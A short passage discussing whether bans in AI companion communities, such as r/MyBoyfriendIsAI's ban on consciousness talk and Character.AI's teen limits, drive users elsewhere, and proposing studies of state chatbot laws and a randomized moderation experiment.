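Strict bans may move people somewhere worse. r/MyBoyfriendIsAI bans discussion of AI consciousness, and people with companions have split over the subject, but this is only weak evidence because nobody has shown that the ban caused the split. Character.AI's limits on teenagers are a much larger example, but it is unclear where those users went. Some may have spent more time with friends, while others may have lied about their age or found a service with fewer safeguards.

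Nine of the state laws take effect during 2027, so researchers could help answer part of this by comparing users in those states with users elsewhere, before and after each law starts. The comparison would test the safeguards in chatbots, not the work of moderators, and companies may spoil it by making the same changes everywhere.

A large forum could test moderation with an experiment. Whenever moderators deleted a post that praised withdrawing from friends, they could randomly send the member either the standard notice alone or the notice and a friendly private message. Researchers could then compare how the two groups were doing a few months later, including members who had left the forum.
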